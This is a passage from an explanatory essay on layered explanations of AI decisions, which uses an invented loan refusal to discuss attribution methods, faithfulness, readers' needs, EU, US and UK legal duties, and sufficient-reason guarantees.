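# Layered Explanations of AI Decisions: Plain Language on Top, Faithful Detail Beneath

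## What a layered explanation is and what it has to be faithful to

A layered explanation is an account of an AI model's output in two or more levels of detail. The reader first sees the short layer, usually a sentence or two of plain language, and can open the deeper layers beneath it. Layers are useful because an explanation that a lay reader can use leaves out most of the model, while a complete one is unreadable. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a common image classifier that has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. A list of all of these would describe the model perfectly, but nobody could follow it.

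### A loan refusal in three layers

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. The estimate for one applicant is 34%. The average over all applicants is 20%, and the bank refuses anyone above 30%. A separate program divides the 14-point gap between this applicant and the average among the model's twenty inputs.

| Input | Percentage points |
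|---|---|
| Missed payments | +9 |
| Debt relative to income | +6 |
| Short time at current address | +3 |
| Income | −5 |
| Small inputs that raise the estimate | +4 |
| Small inputs that lower the estimate | −3 |
| Total | +14 |

The two rows above the total cover sixteen small inputs. The four main inputs add up to +13 and the small ones to +1, so the total is 20 + 13 + 1 = 34.

The short layer could be one sentence: "We refused your application mainly because of your missed payments and the size of your debts relative to your income." The applicant could then open a second layer showing the four main factors: "Our model put your risk of default at 34%. The average is 20% and our limit is 30%. Missed payments added 9 points, debt relative to income added 6, and a short time at your address added 3. Your income lowered the risk by 5 points. Sixteen smaller factors together added 1." The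 deepest layer would hold all twenty rows of the table and the model's documentation, which would cover what the model predicts and over what period, which past loans the bank trained it on, how often it is wrong, and how the separate program calculated the points.

Tables of this kind are in use. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built one for social workers in a Colorado county who use a model with 461 inputs to help screen reports of child abuse. Early users complained that there were too many factors, so the table now opens with the ten that contributed most and has a button to show the rest.

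Layering is older than AI explanation. Interface designers call it progressive disclosure, as when a print window shows the number of copies and keeps less common settings behind a button. Writers of privacy notices adopted the same form, with a few lines on who collects the data and why, and a link to the full policy. In machine learning, *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) points to a design that Van de Merckt and Decaestecker proposed in 1995. It has a deep level built for the task, a shallow level built for comprehension, and a function that translates from the deep level to the shallow one. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of a music recommender, suggested letting users open the more abstract explanations on demand. Springer and Whittaker later proposed progressive disclosure for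 algorithmic systems.

*Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes a tool that would first give a short reason, then show the passages that influenced the classification, then rank the model's inputs. This design is meant to spare novices effort and give experts something they can verify, without loss of accuracy. All of this is future work. The first planned trial compares a text reason with the same reason plus highlighted passages, so it would mostly test the short layer.

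### The terms

The model here is a formula, learned from past loans, that turns twenty inputs into a percentage. An explainer is a method for explaining the model's output. The bank's model produces only the number 34%, and everything else in the table comes from the explainer. Each row is an attribution, which is the explainer's estimate of how much one input raised or lowered the output.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is a widely used explainer. Its central idea is addition. The output for one person equals a base value plus one attribution per input:

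output = base value + attribution 1 + attribution 2 + … + attribution M

The base value is the model's average output, which is 20% in the loan example. SHAP starts there, adds the facts about the applicant one at a time, and records how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step usually depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. If the model is a weighted sum, and under the usual assumption that the inputs are independent, an input's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the bank's model adds 3 points for every missed payment, the applicant has missed four, and the average applicant has missed one. The attribution for missed payments is then 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 points.

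A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, so that people can examine the simple one instead. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), works this way. To explain the loan decision, it would generate thousands of variations on the application, run the bank's model on each, and fit a short weighted sum to the results, counting the closest variations most. The sum describes the model's behaviour only for applications close to this one. An input that decides this case may matter little across the bank's customers, and vice versa.

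Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Kulesza and colleagues split it in two, using terms from formal logic. Soundness is the extent to which each statement in the explanation is true of the model ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers everything that mattered in the model ("the whole truth"). A designer gives up soundness by explaining a simpler model than the real one, and completeness by showing only part of the real one. If the table is right, the bank's one-sentence reason is sound but very incomplete, because it leaves out eighteen of the twenty inputs, including the income that counted in the applicant's favour.

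"Completeness" has other meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. Gilpin and colleagues use it to mean accuracy. In work on attributions it often means that the numbers add up to the gap between the output and the base value, as in *Do not explain without context* by Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021). The loan table passes that test, but it would also pass with the +9 and the +6 swapped, so a correct total doesn't show that the rows are correct.

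Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of both whether the model was right and whether the explanation is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. They also describe an imaginary text classifier whose explainer highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked, so better decisions, though useful, do not measure faithfulness.

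Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation short of the model itself to be perfectly faithful, so they call for measuring faithfulness by degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats validation as still an open problem for language models, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and researchers must rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary with the task and the model. A loan model with twenty inputs is easier to test, because the bank can change one input and run the model again.

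### Four links between the model and the reader's belief

An explanation reaches a reader in four stages: the model, the explainer's output, the wording, and the belief the reader forms. An error can enter at any stage and usually persists through the later ones.

An explanation has to be faithful to the model, even when the model is wrong about the applicant. Suppose the credit bureau has put another person's missed payments on the applicant's file. The estimate of 34% is then wrong, but an explanation that attributes 9 points to missed payments is still faithful, because that is how the model used the file. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured a related gap using medical insurance costs. A neural network accounted for 87% of the variation in real costs (an R² of 0.87), and an ordinary linear model fitted to the same data accounted for 78%. A linear surrogate fitted to imitate the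 network accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in real costs, less than the ordinary linear model. The surrogate's faithfulness to the network therefore did not make it a good guide to what drives insurance costs.

So an explanation should state what it is meant to be faithful to. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between model and data depends on how the explanation will be used. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to learn about the world, and any one model is a means to that. A refused loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, because the bank acted on that model.

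**The explainer's output.** SHAP's variants differ in how they estimate what the model would have produced without some of the inputs. One variant preserves the correlations in the data, and it can give points to an input the model never used. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of five-year mortality without body mass index, and this variant still assigned importance to body mass index because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. In the loan, the +3 for a short time at the address could be the same kind of artefact. If so, the applicant could stay there for ten years without changing the score. Another variant breaks the correlations and gives points only to inputs the model uses. On real loan data, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's top-ranked inputs to the average, one after another, and predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from this second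 variant.

An explanation also depends on the comparison group. Woźnica and colleagues explained one applicant's credit score three times using the same model. Compared with all applicants, and with those who had repaid, monthly income was the most important factor. Compared with those who had defaulted, late payments and the use of revolving credit mattered more than income, and the effect of revolving credit changed direction. In the invented loan example, if the bank compared the applicant with past defaulters, and they had missed five payments on average, the attribution for missed payments would be 3 × (4 − 5) = −3 instead of +9. Both values are correct, but for different comparison groups. The 20% average therefore belongs in the second layer, and the choice of comparison group belongs in the documentation.

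Explanations also differ in which output they explain. For a credit-risk model, *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that attributions differ depending on whether they explain the probability of default, its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) or the yes-or-no decision, and that the three start from different base values. It recommends explaining the decision when the model is used to accept or reject applications. The loan table explains the estimate of 34%, but the refusal also depends on the 30% limit, so the short layer's "we refused your application because" goes beyond what the table directly explains.

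A person or a language model has to turn the table into prose, and the wording can introduce errors. Income is among the four largest attributions, so a careless writer might write "missed payments, debts and income led to the refusal". All three were main factors, but the sentence is false because income lowered the estimate. The short layer also needs the word "mainly", because without it the layer would imply that nothing else counted against the applicant.

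A sound sentence can still leave the applicant with an unsupported belief, such as that paying off the debt will secure the loan. The attribution of +6 describes this output relative to an average, under one explainer. It does not forecast what the model would produce for a changed application, let alone show that the debt would cause a default. The screeners who worked with Zytek and colleagues raised the same worry about a what-if view of their model, which had not learned causal relationships. They thought coworkers might take the view as advice to act or as a picture of real causes. Readers also oversimplify explanations. Some people in the music study treated a single feature, such as loudness, as the whole reason for a recommendation, including one who had the most sound and complete explanation.

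### The two claims behind layering

Gilpin and colleagues come closest to arguing directly for layers. They hold that it is unethical to simplify the description of a system to win trust if users cannot understand the limits of the simplification, and worse if the simplification hides undesirable traits. They recommend also offering more detailed descriptions, even if these are harder to read. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user better. Layered explanations are meant to have a version suited to the user on top and a descriptive one beneath. Whether they succeed depends on two independent claims.

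The omission claim is that a short statement can leave out most of the model without saying anything false, so completeness can drop while soundness stays high. Besold and Uckelman set a looser standard, under which a practical explanation need only approximate the truth. They point out that Newtonian mechanics, though an approximation, still explains a great deal. They also cite a doctor who spares a patient confusing or irrelevant detail, but that case fits the omission claim at least as well, since the doctor can leave things out without stating a falsehood. Jacovi and Goldberg show the risk of the looser standard with the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending. If the judge believes the attached explanation, they may act on it with legal consequences, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. A loan refusal is more like the judge's case than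 the physics example, because the applicant may contest the decision or rearrange their finances based on one sentence.

To support the omission claim, a researcher would have to compare each statement in the short layer with the model, not just with the explainer's table, and find out what people conclude from that layer. A prediction test asks readers to predict the model's output on new cases from the explanation. An applicant who expects a higher income to raise the estimated risk has drawn a false conclusion from the short layer, whatever its wording. Helpfulness ratings can't replace this test. Screeners in the Sibyl study marked the table of contributions as helpful in 91.8% of their case reviews, which is good evidence that they valued it, but the ratings did not test whether they understood the model.

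The checking claim is that deeper layers let a reader test the short one. Supporting it requires evidence that readers open those layers and that those who do can recognise a bad short layer. An experimenter could plant a sentence blaming the decision on the applicant's income above a table that lists income at −5, and count how many people notice, with and without access to the table. The deeper layer must also be faithful. If the explainer has wrongly given 3 points to the time at the address, any sentence based on the table will agree with it, and a diligent reader will be falsely reassured. An applicant can check the sentence against the table, but checking the table against the model requires running the model, which the applicant usually cannot do.

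## Establishing what readers and the law require

A loan applicant may need an explanation of why the lender refused them, while an auditor needs to know whether the lender's model works. A designer who starts by writing the short layer will tend to serve whichever reader they had in mind. It is safer to start by listing the readers and what each must be able to do.

*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) lists five audiences identified in earlier work: the people who build a system, its owners, regulators, experts in the field such as doctors and bankers, and lay users together with wider society. Its framework has three levels. The algorithmic level is meant to keep explanations faithful to the model, the human-centred level brings in users' expertise, and the social level, which a language model could write, makes the result understandable to non-experts.

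The framework works less well as a plan for layers. It assigns fidelity to the algorithmic level, although a lay reader who sees only the social level needs a faithful explanation as much as anyone. It also assigns explanations by audience, but the same reader's needs can change. A bank customer may want a one-line reason on Monday and by Friday be drafting a complaint that requires details the framework would give to bankers. The framework rests on illustrative case studies, so it is best used as a reminder of who might be reading.

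### From needs to layers

A more useful list states each need as a task that a person could pass or fail. "The applicant understands the decision" is too vague to design for. "After reading, the applicant can name the main facts that counted against them" is something a designer can test. The designer then writes down the information each task requires and gives each item a layer. For a refusal, the result might look like this:

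| Reader's task | What the reader needs | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the refusal | The main facts that counted against them, and the part a model played | Short layer |
| Contest the refusal | The news that they can, and how | Short layer |
| Contest the refusal | The data used and its source, the limit they missed, and which changes would have altered the result | First deeper layer |
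| Decide whether to rely on the output | A warning if the case is unlike those the model learned from | Short layer |
| Decide whether to rely on the output | Error rates on similar cases, and relevant facts the model never receives | First deeper layer |
| Audit the system | The model, every attribution, the explainer's settings, the training data and past decisions | Deepest layer, parts of it open only to auditors |

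An item belongs in the short layer if most readers need it, or if a reader without it wouldn't know to look for it. The right to a human review meets the second condition, because people who don't know they can contest a decision are unlikely to open a page about contesting it. Other items go in the first layer that someone doing the task would open. Some items, such as other customers' records, can't go in any layer the applicant sees. The designer should list these too, since somebody has to check the short layer against them.

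The designer can then check which tasks on the list readers can't complete using only the short layer. Those tasks depend on readers opening a more detailed layer, which many won't do.

### What people ask for

Asking readers what they want helps to fill in the list, but their answers depend on how the question is asked. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* reports a survey of 60 people about a proposed tool that would classify patients' reviews of doctors and hospitals as positive or negative and explain each classification. Of these people, 45% preferred explanations that combined text with visuals or keywords, 27% preferred text alone, 20% highlighted keywords and 8% graphs alone. The 72% who wanted text in some form are a good reason to put a sentence on top. The survey supports layering less strongly, because someone who wants text and visuals may want to see both at once.

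Simplicity came up most in the open-ended answers. Eighteen people asked for a tool that was easy to use, and 17 gave complexity as a reason to avoid it. One pointed out that a tool harder to use than skimming the reviews would be no help. Five objected to too much information.

Respondents showed much more interest in explanations when the survey suggested them. About 82% agreed that explanations would increase their trust, but only eight people (13%) mentioned explanation or transparency when asked openly what would attract them to the tool. Four (7%) said opacity would put them off, while 18 (30%) named inaccuracy. One respondent disliked the idea of a tool with no way to see the original review. A deeper layer could easily show the review, since the tool already holds it, and readers could then check the classification without knowing anything about the model.

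The 60 patients were unusual in that 95% had a university degree and 70% reported intermediate or advanced knowledge of AI. They judged only a description of the tool, which was still a proposal. In separate interviews, one of five AI specialists suggested starting with a summary and letting users explore further, but this layered design was also still a plan. The survey therefore supports putting a brief text on top, at least for educated readers, but does not show that people will open the detail beneath it.

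The child-welfare screeners who worked with Zytek and colleagues changed their requests once they had a tool to use. In interviews beforehand, 19 screeners wanted to know why the model gave a particular score, how much each factor mattered, what steps the model took and what could change the score. Thirteen screeners later completed 73 case reviews with the tool. The only view they used consistently was the table of factors for the case at hand. They marked the what-if view as helpful in 16% of reviews and a page about past cases with the same score in 21%. They never marked as helpful the page on which factors matter to the model in general.

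Lack of time is a likely reason. A screening team spends five to ten minutes on a case, mostly on the details of the file. Screeners thought the general pages would be more useful in training. People can therefore need some information at a time other than when they are deciding a case, and if a designer puts everything beneath the score, they may not have time to open it.

Screeners also wanted the explanation in their own vocabulary. They sort facts into "risk factors" and "protective factors", so the designers avoided the engineers' term "positive contribution", which means a higher risk score but could easily be mistaken for good news. They also replaced true-or-false entries with plain statements such as "child does not have siblings".

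A translation like this can go too far. One screener saw that the table listed two parents' missing dates of birth as strongly protective, and could not imagine why that would protect a child. The row makes little sense as a statement about the family, but it may have described the model accurately. If the designers had dropped it to suit their readers, they would have hidden a possible defect. The short layer can start with information about the case, as long as the deeper layer still shows the model's odd reasons.

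The 2021 Sibyl study used synthetic data for the factors and did not measure whether the screeners made better decisions, so it is evidence only of what they would consult. Its participants were all professionals or researchers. A parent who wants to contest an investigation might need the information that a busy screener ignores.

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, asked more directly how much detail people like. Their system explains the conclusions of a logical reasoning program, for instance that a certain boat was fishing illegally. It starts with the full chain of inference and applies up to three rules in order, each removing one type of information. Each rule adds a simpler layer on top, from which a reader should still be able to reach the conclusion.

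Blom and colleagues tested explanations about maritime patrol and weather prediction on 123 members of the public and five industry experts. Participants tended to prefer the more complex explanations, but without the low-level logical steps. They rated complex explanations lower if these included common knowledge or background they considered unnecessary. What they considered unnecessary varied by scenario and person, and the experts did not need the background.

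The earlier experiments that Blom and colleagues review don't yield a simple rule either. Lombrozo found that people favoured simple explanations of invented diseases, but switched to complex ones when told that these were more probable. Zemla and colleagues found that readers rated explanations from Reddit, Wikipedia and a science website more highly when they gave more causes. Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people liked details even when the details had no causal bearing on the event, which is a reason not to let ratings decide the content.

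The patient survey seems to favour simplicity and the experiments complexity, but their participants were in different positions. The survey respondents were imagining a tool meant to save them time, whereas Blom's participants had agreed to read explanations, so a longer one was little extra burden. A reasonable compromise is a very brief top layer, a second layer that gives many causes, and a bottom layer with the logical or numerical steps. This design is still a guess, and readers' preferences are a poor predictor of how well they perform with an explanation.

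### European data protection law

The law also sets requirements that few survey respondents would think to mention. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give people information in a concise and intelligible form and in plain language (Article 12). It also entitles anyone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences (Articles 13 to 15), so the information must be substantive as well as concise. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person consented, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result (Article 22).

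Data protection regulators proposed layers to reconcile the two. Their 2018 EU guidelines on transparency recommend that the first layer of an online privacy notice describe who uses the data, why, and what rights people have. It should also cover whatever will affect people most or might surprise them, and the complete information should be available in one place. These guidelines concern notices about data use in general, but the test of surprise also works well for individual decisions. If a lender's model relied on something an applicant would never expect, the short layer should mention it. In 2020 the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute applied the idea to AI. They advised organisations to start with the types of explanation that matter most to the person and offer the rest in a further layer.

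The most important ruling on individual explanations is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that this score did not match the profile behind the refusal.

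An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum that CK should receive: her data, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that are given the same value. The expert added a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an unofficial press release about the case, adds that she must understand how the company used them. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it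 might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the score sent to her differed from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

A good short layer could therefore satisfy much of the duty to explain the logic. It could name the data that mattered and state, for example, that the applicant would have passed with two fewer missed payments. The lender has to rerun the model on changed data to find this out, and the statement must be true of the model that made the decision. CK's case shows that a short, clear explanation can still describe the wrong calculation.

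The short layer would not satisfy a full access request. People have a separate right to see the personal data an organisation holds on them so that they can correct it, and they need to see that data if the error is in their file rather than in the model.

The ruling also affects who can check the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to establish for herself that the explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice answered by defining the duty to explain, and did not adopt the expert's list. If a company believes that the required information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. In such cases an official reads the deepest layer first, and the applicant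 may see only part of it or none. This protects applicants only if an official examines the material, which can take a long time. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that CK was owed an explanation, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR rules on automated decisions leave a gap where a person makes the final decision with the help of a model. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation. It must cover the AI system's role in the procedure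 and the main elements of the decision.

A short layer that gave only the reasons would fall short of this. "We refused you because of missed payments" gives a main element of the decision but does not mention a model or whether a loan officer could overrule it. One more sentence could add this: "A computer model estimated your risk, and a loan officer reviewed the estimate and made the decision." That sentence has to be faithful to the bank's procedure, which explainers do not test. If officers approve every estimate without reading the file, the sentence is misleading even if the attributions are accurate.

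It is not entirely clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 began to apply, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the Act's duties. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows that the general start date remained 2 August 2026, while the requirements for Annex III systems moved to 2 December 2027. The new wording, given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of the exceptions to the general start date mentions it, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

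Applicants may not be able to rely on the right in Article 86 yet, for two reasons. First, the right concerns high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed, so a court might conclude that the right applies to no system until December 2027. Second, the Act exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the relevant Chapter III date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards, although those of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 does not cover its existing credit model.

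Even if the right applies now, the organisation that owes the explanation may struggle to produce one, because the supplier's duty under the Act to provide instructions that help users interpret a system's output has been postponed. Until that duty starts, an organisation that buys a model needs a contract to get the deeper layers of explanation from the supplier.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

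US law comes closest to accepting a short layer on its own. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can list "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short.

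The bank's sentence about missed payments and debts in the earlier loan example would probably be legally sufficient. It would give an applicant a rough understanding of the refusal, but little to contest it with. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly addresses this. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about their rights to get a free copy and dispute errors. In effect, the short notice must direct the applicant to a more detailed layer held by another company.

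The reasons in the notice must be the real ones, and the lender needs more than the notice to establish them. For scoring systems, the commentary says a lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or below all applicants. As with attributions, the choice of comparison group can change which factors rank highest. Two lenders using the same model could therefore lawfully give the same applicant different reasons, and neither would have to disclose its comparison group in the notice.

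The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender can't excuse itself by arguing that its model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that a lender can't just tick the nearest item on a sample form if that item doesn't reflect the actual reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether either circular is still in effect before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

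### Two-tier records in the United Kingdom

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, gives public bodies a two-tier template for publishing records of the algorithmic tools they use. Tier 1 is a short description for the general public, with a contact address. Tier 2 gives specialists more detail, including who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into decisions, what data it uses, how people oversee it and which risks the public body has identified. Government policy requires central departments and certain other public bodies to use the standard for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

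From Tier 1 alone, someone would learn that a department uses a tool and whom to ask about it. Tier 2 would help a journalist or researcher decide what to investigate, though an auditor would still need the model and its data. Neither tier explains an individual decision, because each record describes a tool as a whole. A person refused a benefit would need a short explanation of their own case, and the public record could serve as part of the documentation beneath it.

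## Deciding how much the short layer can leave out

The law and a list of readers' tasks determine part of what a short layer must contain, such as the right to a human review, but seldom how many of the model's reasons it should give. The bank's sentence in the loan example names two of the model's twenty inputs, and a designer could argue for one, three or four. Each extra input brings the explanation closer to the model but gives the reader more to take in. A designer can measure both effects, at least roughly, before choosing.

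### Error against complexity

LIME, the explainer that imitates a model near one case, turns the choice into a sum. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the explanation that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model and g is a candidate explanation, such as a weighted sum or a small decision tree. L is g's error in imitating f, and the weighting πₓ makes errors count more on cases that resemble x, the case being explained. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which can be the number of non-zero weights in a weighted sum or the depth of a decision tree.

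The penalty for each input determines how many inputs the short layer includes, as some invented figures show. Suppose that, across applications similar to the refused one, a weighted sum of two inputs differs from the bank's estimate by 4 points on average, a sum of four inputs by 2 points, and a sum of all twenty by half a point. If the penalty is half a point per input, the totals are 5, 4 and 10.5, so the four-input sum is best. If the penalty is 1.5 points, the totals are 7, 8 and 30.5, so the two-input sum is best. The mathematics doesn't determine the penalty, so the designer has to set it by judgement or by testing versions on readers. The number of inputs is also only a crude measure of the reader's effort, since "income" is much easier to understand than "utilisation of revolving credit".

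Shortening a LIME explanation can also change the weights of the inputs that remain, because LIME refits them when it drops an input, and they may absorb part of that input's effect. Missed payments could get 9 points in a version with four inputs and 11 in a version with two. If the bank used the two-input version for its short layer and the four-input version for its second layer, the numbers wouldn't match. The bank can avoid this by using a single table for both layers and hiding some of its rows in the short one.

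### What a share of the attributions measures

With a table of attributions, a designer can keep the largest rows and report their share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the loan table, the total is 9 + 6 + 3 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 30 points. Missed payments and debt, the two factors in the bank's sentence, account for 15 points, or 50%. The four main factors account for 23 points, or 77%.

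The calculation has to ignore the signs because opposing factors would otherwise cancel out. Missed payments and debt together add 15 points, but the net total for the whole table is only 14, so keeping the signs would put the coverage of the bank's sentence at 107%.

If the attributions are right, the 77% figure rules out a large effect from any single omitted input for this applicant. Together, the sixteen inputs outside the top four raised the estimate by 4 points and lowered it by 3. The 50% figure rules out less, because the omitted half includes the 5 points that income took off.

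Neither share is a probability that the decision would stand, because the calculation does not include the bank's 30% limit, on which the refusal depends. Applicants at 31% and 60% could have the same coverage, although a small change would reverse only the first applicant's refusal.

The share also depends on how the bank divides its data. Suppose the model received missed card, phone and mortgage payments as three separate inputs worth 3 points each. The two largest rows would then be debt and income, with 11 of the 30 points (37%) between them, and missed payments could disappear from the short layer even though together they still mattered most. A designer should therefore group closely related inputs before ranking them.

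### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that settles the decision. In its strict form, if the inputs in the set keep the applicant's values, the model gives the same decision whatever values the other inputs take. Such sets are often too long to be useful, so researchers also define a looser form that allows exceptions. A set of inputs S is then a sufficient reason at level δ if

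Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S ] ≥ δ

where x is the applicant and z is another applicant drawn at random from those with the same values on S. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the example of a bank customer who wants a reason at the 95% level for a refused loan. The bank would list a few facts from the application such that 95% of applicants who share them would also be refused.

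We can do the same calculation for the invented loan if we also assume that the bank's model is a weighted sum, that its inputs vary independently, and that each contribution follows a bell curve around zero. The standard deviations are 3 points for missed payments, 3 for debt, 2 for time at the address, 4 for income, and 2 for the sixteen small inputs combined.

| Inputs that keep the applicant's values | Share of absolute attribution | Average estimated risk | Chance of refusal |
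|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 6% |
| Missed payments | 30% | 29% | 43% |
| Missed payments, debt | 50% | 35% | 85% |
| Missed payments, debt, time at address | 60% | 38% | 96% |
| Missed payments, debt, time at address, income | 77% | 33% | 93% |
| All twenty | 100% | 34% | 100% |

Applicants with the same missed payments have an average estimate of 20 + 9 = 29%. The bank refuses one of them only if the other nineteen inputs add more than 1 point, which happens 43% of the time. Among applicants who also have the same debt, the average rises to 35%, and the other eighteen inputs must subtract at least 5 points to prevent a refusal. Short sets usually give weaker guarantees because every input outside the set can vary, and enough of them may vary in the applicant's favour to prevent a refusal.

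Income is an exception in the table. Adding it lowers the chance of refusal from 96% to 93%, because this applicant's income counted in their favour. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a longer set of facts never gives a weaker guarantee on average over all cases, but confirm that it can in a single case. A designer who only maximised the probability would therefore leave income out and give the applicant only facts that counted against them. Those facts would strongly support the refusal but explain the decision poorly. It is better to choose facts that suit the reader's tasks, then use the probability to check how far they support the decision.

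Which inputs an explanation includes can matter more than how many. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a small model with five yes-or-no inputs. Among explanations that include two inputs, the best keeps the decision the same in 7 out of 8 combinations of the other three, while the worst does so in only 1 out of 8.

Guaranteeing the decision can also make an explanation much longer. In another of their examples, a model has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, all of them "yes". The first is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth 1, and the model accepts a total of 1,250 or more. To guarantee acceptance, an explanation has to list the first input and any 250 others. Listing the first input alone gives a probability of acceptance above 99.9999%, since about half of the other 999 will be "yes" by chance and only 250 need to be. Adding 250 more inputs to the short layer would therefore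 make it almost no more reliable. There would also be an enormous number of equally short explanations that guarantee acceptance, one for every choice of 250 inputs, so being as short as possible would not make any of them *the* reason.

That near-certainty depends on assuming that the other inputs are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If each were "yes" only one time in five, about 200 of them would be "yes" on average, and the probability of acceptance would fall below 0.01%, even with the same model and explanation. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) therefore bases its guarantees on the distribution of realistic inputs. A bank would have to do the same, because debt, income and missed payments tend to be correlated in real applicants, though they are not in the table above. The bank should also say which population a figure such as 85% refers to.

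Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for a computer. Bassan and colleagues show that no efficient method can guarantee a sufficient reason within any fixed multiple of the shortest length, even for a single decision by a neural network or a large collection of decision trees. This result relies on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. A lender should therefore not promise applicants the shortest possible reason.

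Checking a set that somebody has already chosen is much easier. The bank can draw realistic applicants who share the listed facts, run the model on each and count the refusals. By the formula that Subercaseaux and colleagues use, about 4,600 runs are enough to estimate the probability of refusal to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. They point out that a customer would hardly care whether the true figure was 95% or 94.9997%, but a company that promised more than it could support might mislead people and face legal trouble. The bank could round its figure down and put it in the second layer: "We would refuse at least 80 in 100 applicants with your record of missed payments and your level of debt."

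### A common rule with additions for unusual cases

All these methods shorten the explanation of one decision. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) instead tried to reduce how much a person has to learn about a model over many decisions. To estimate the price that the model would predict for a house, their explanation multiplies each input by a factor and adds the results to a constant. If the factor for living area is $95,000 per thousand square feet, a 2,000-square-foot house gets $190,000 from its area.

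A single set of factors for all houses is easy to remember but inaccurate, because large houses follow different patterns. Local explanations, which LIME produces, are closer to the model but give different factors for each house. Incremental XAI lies between them, and builds its explanation in three steps:

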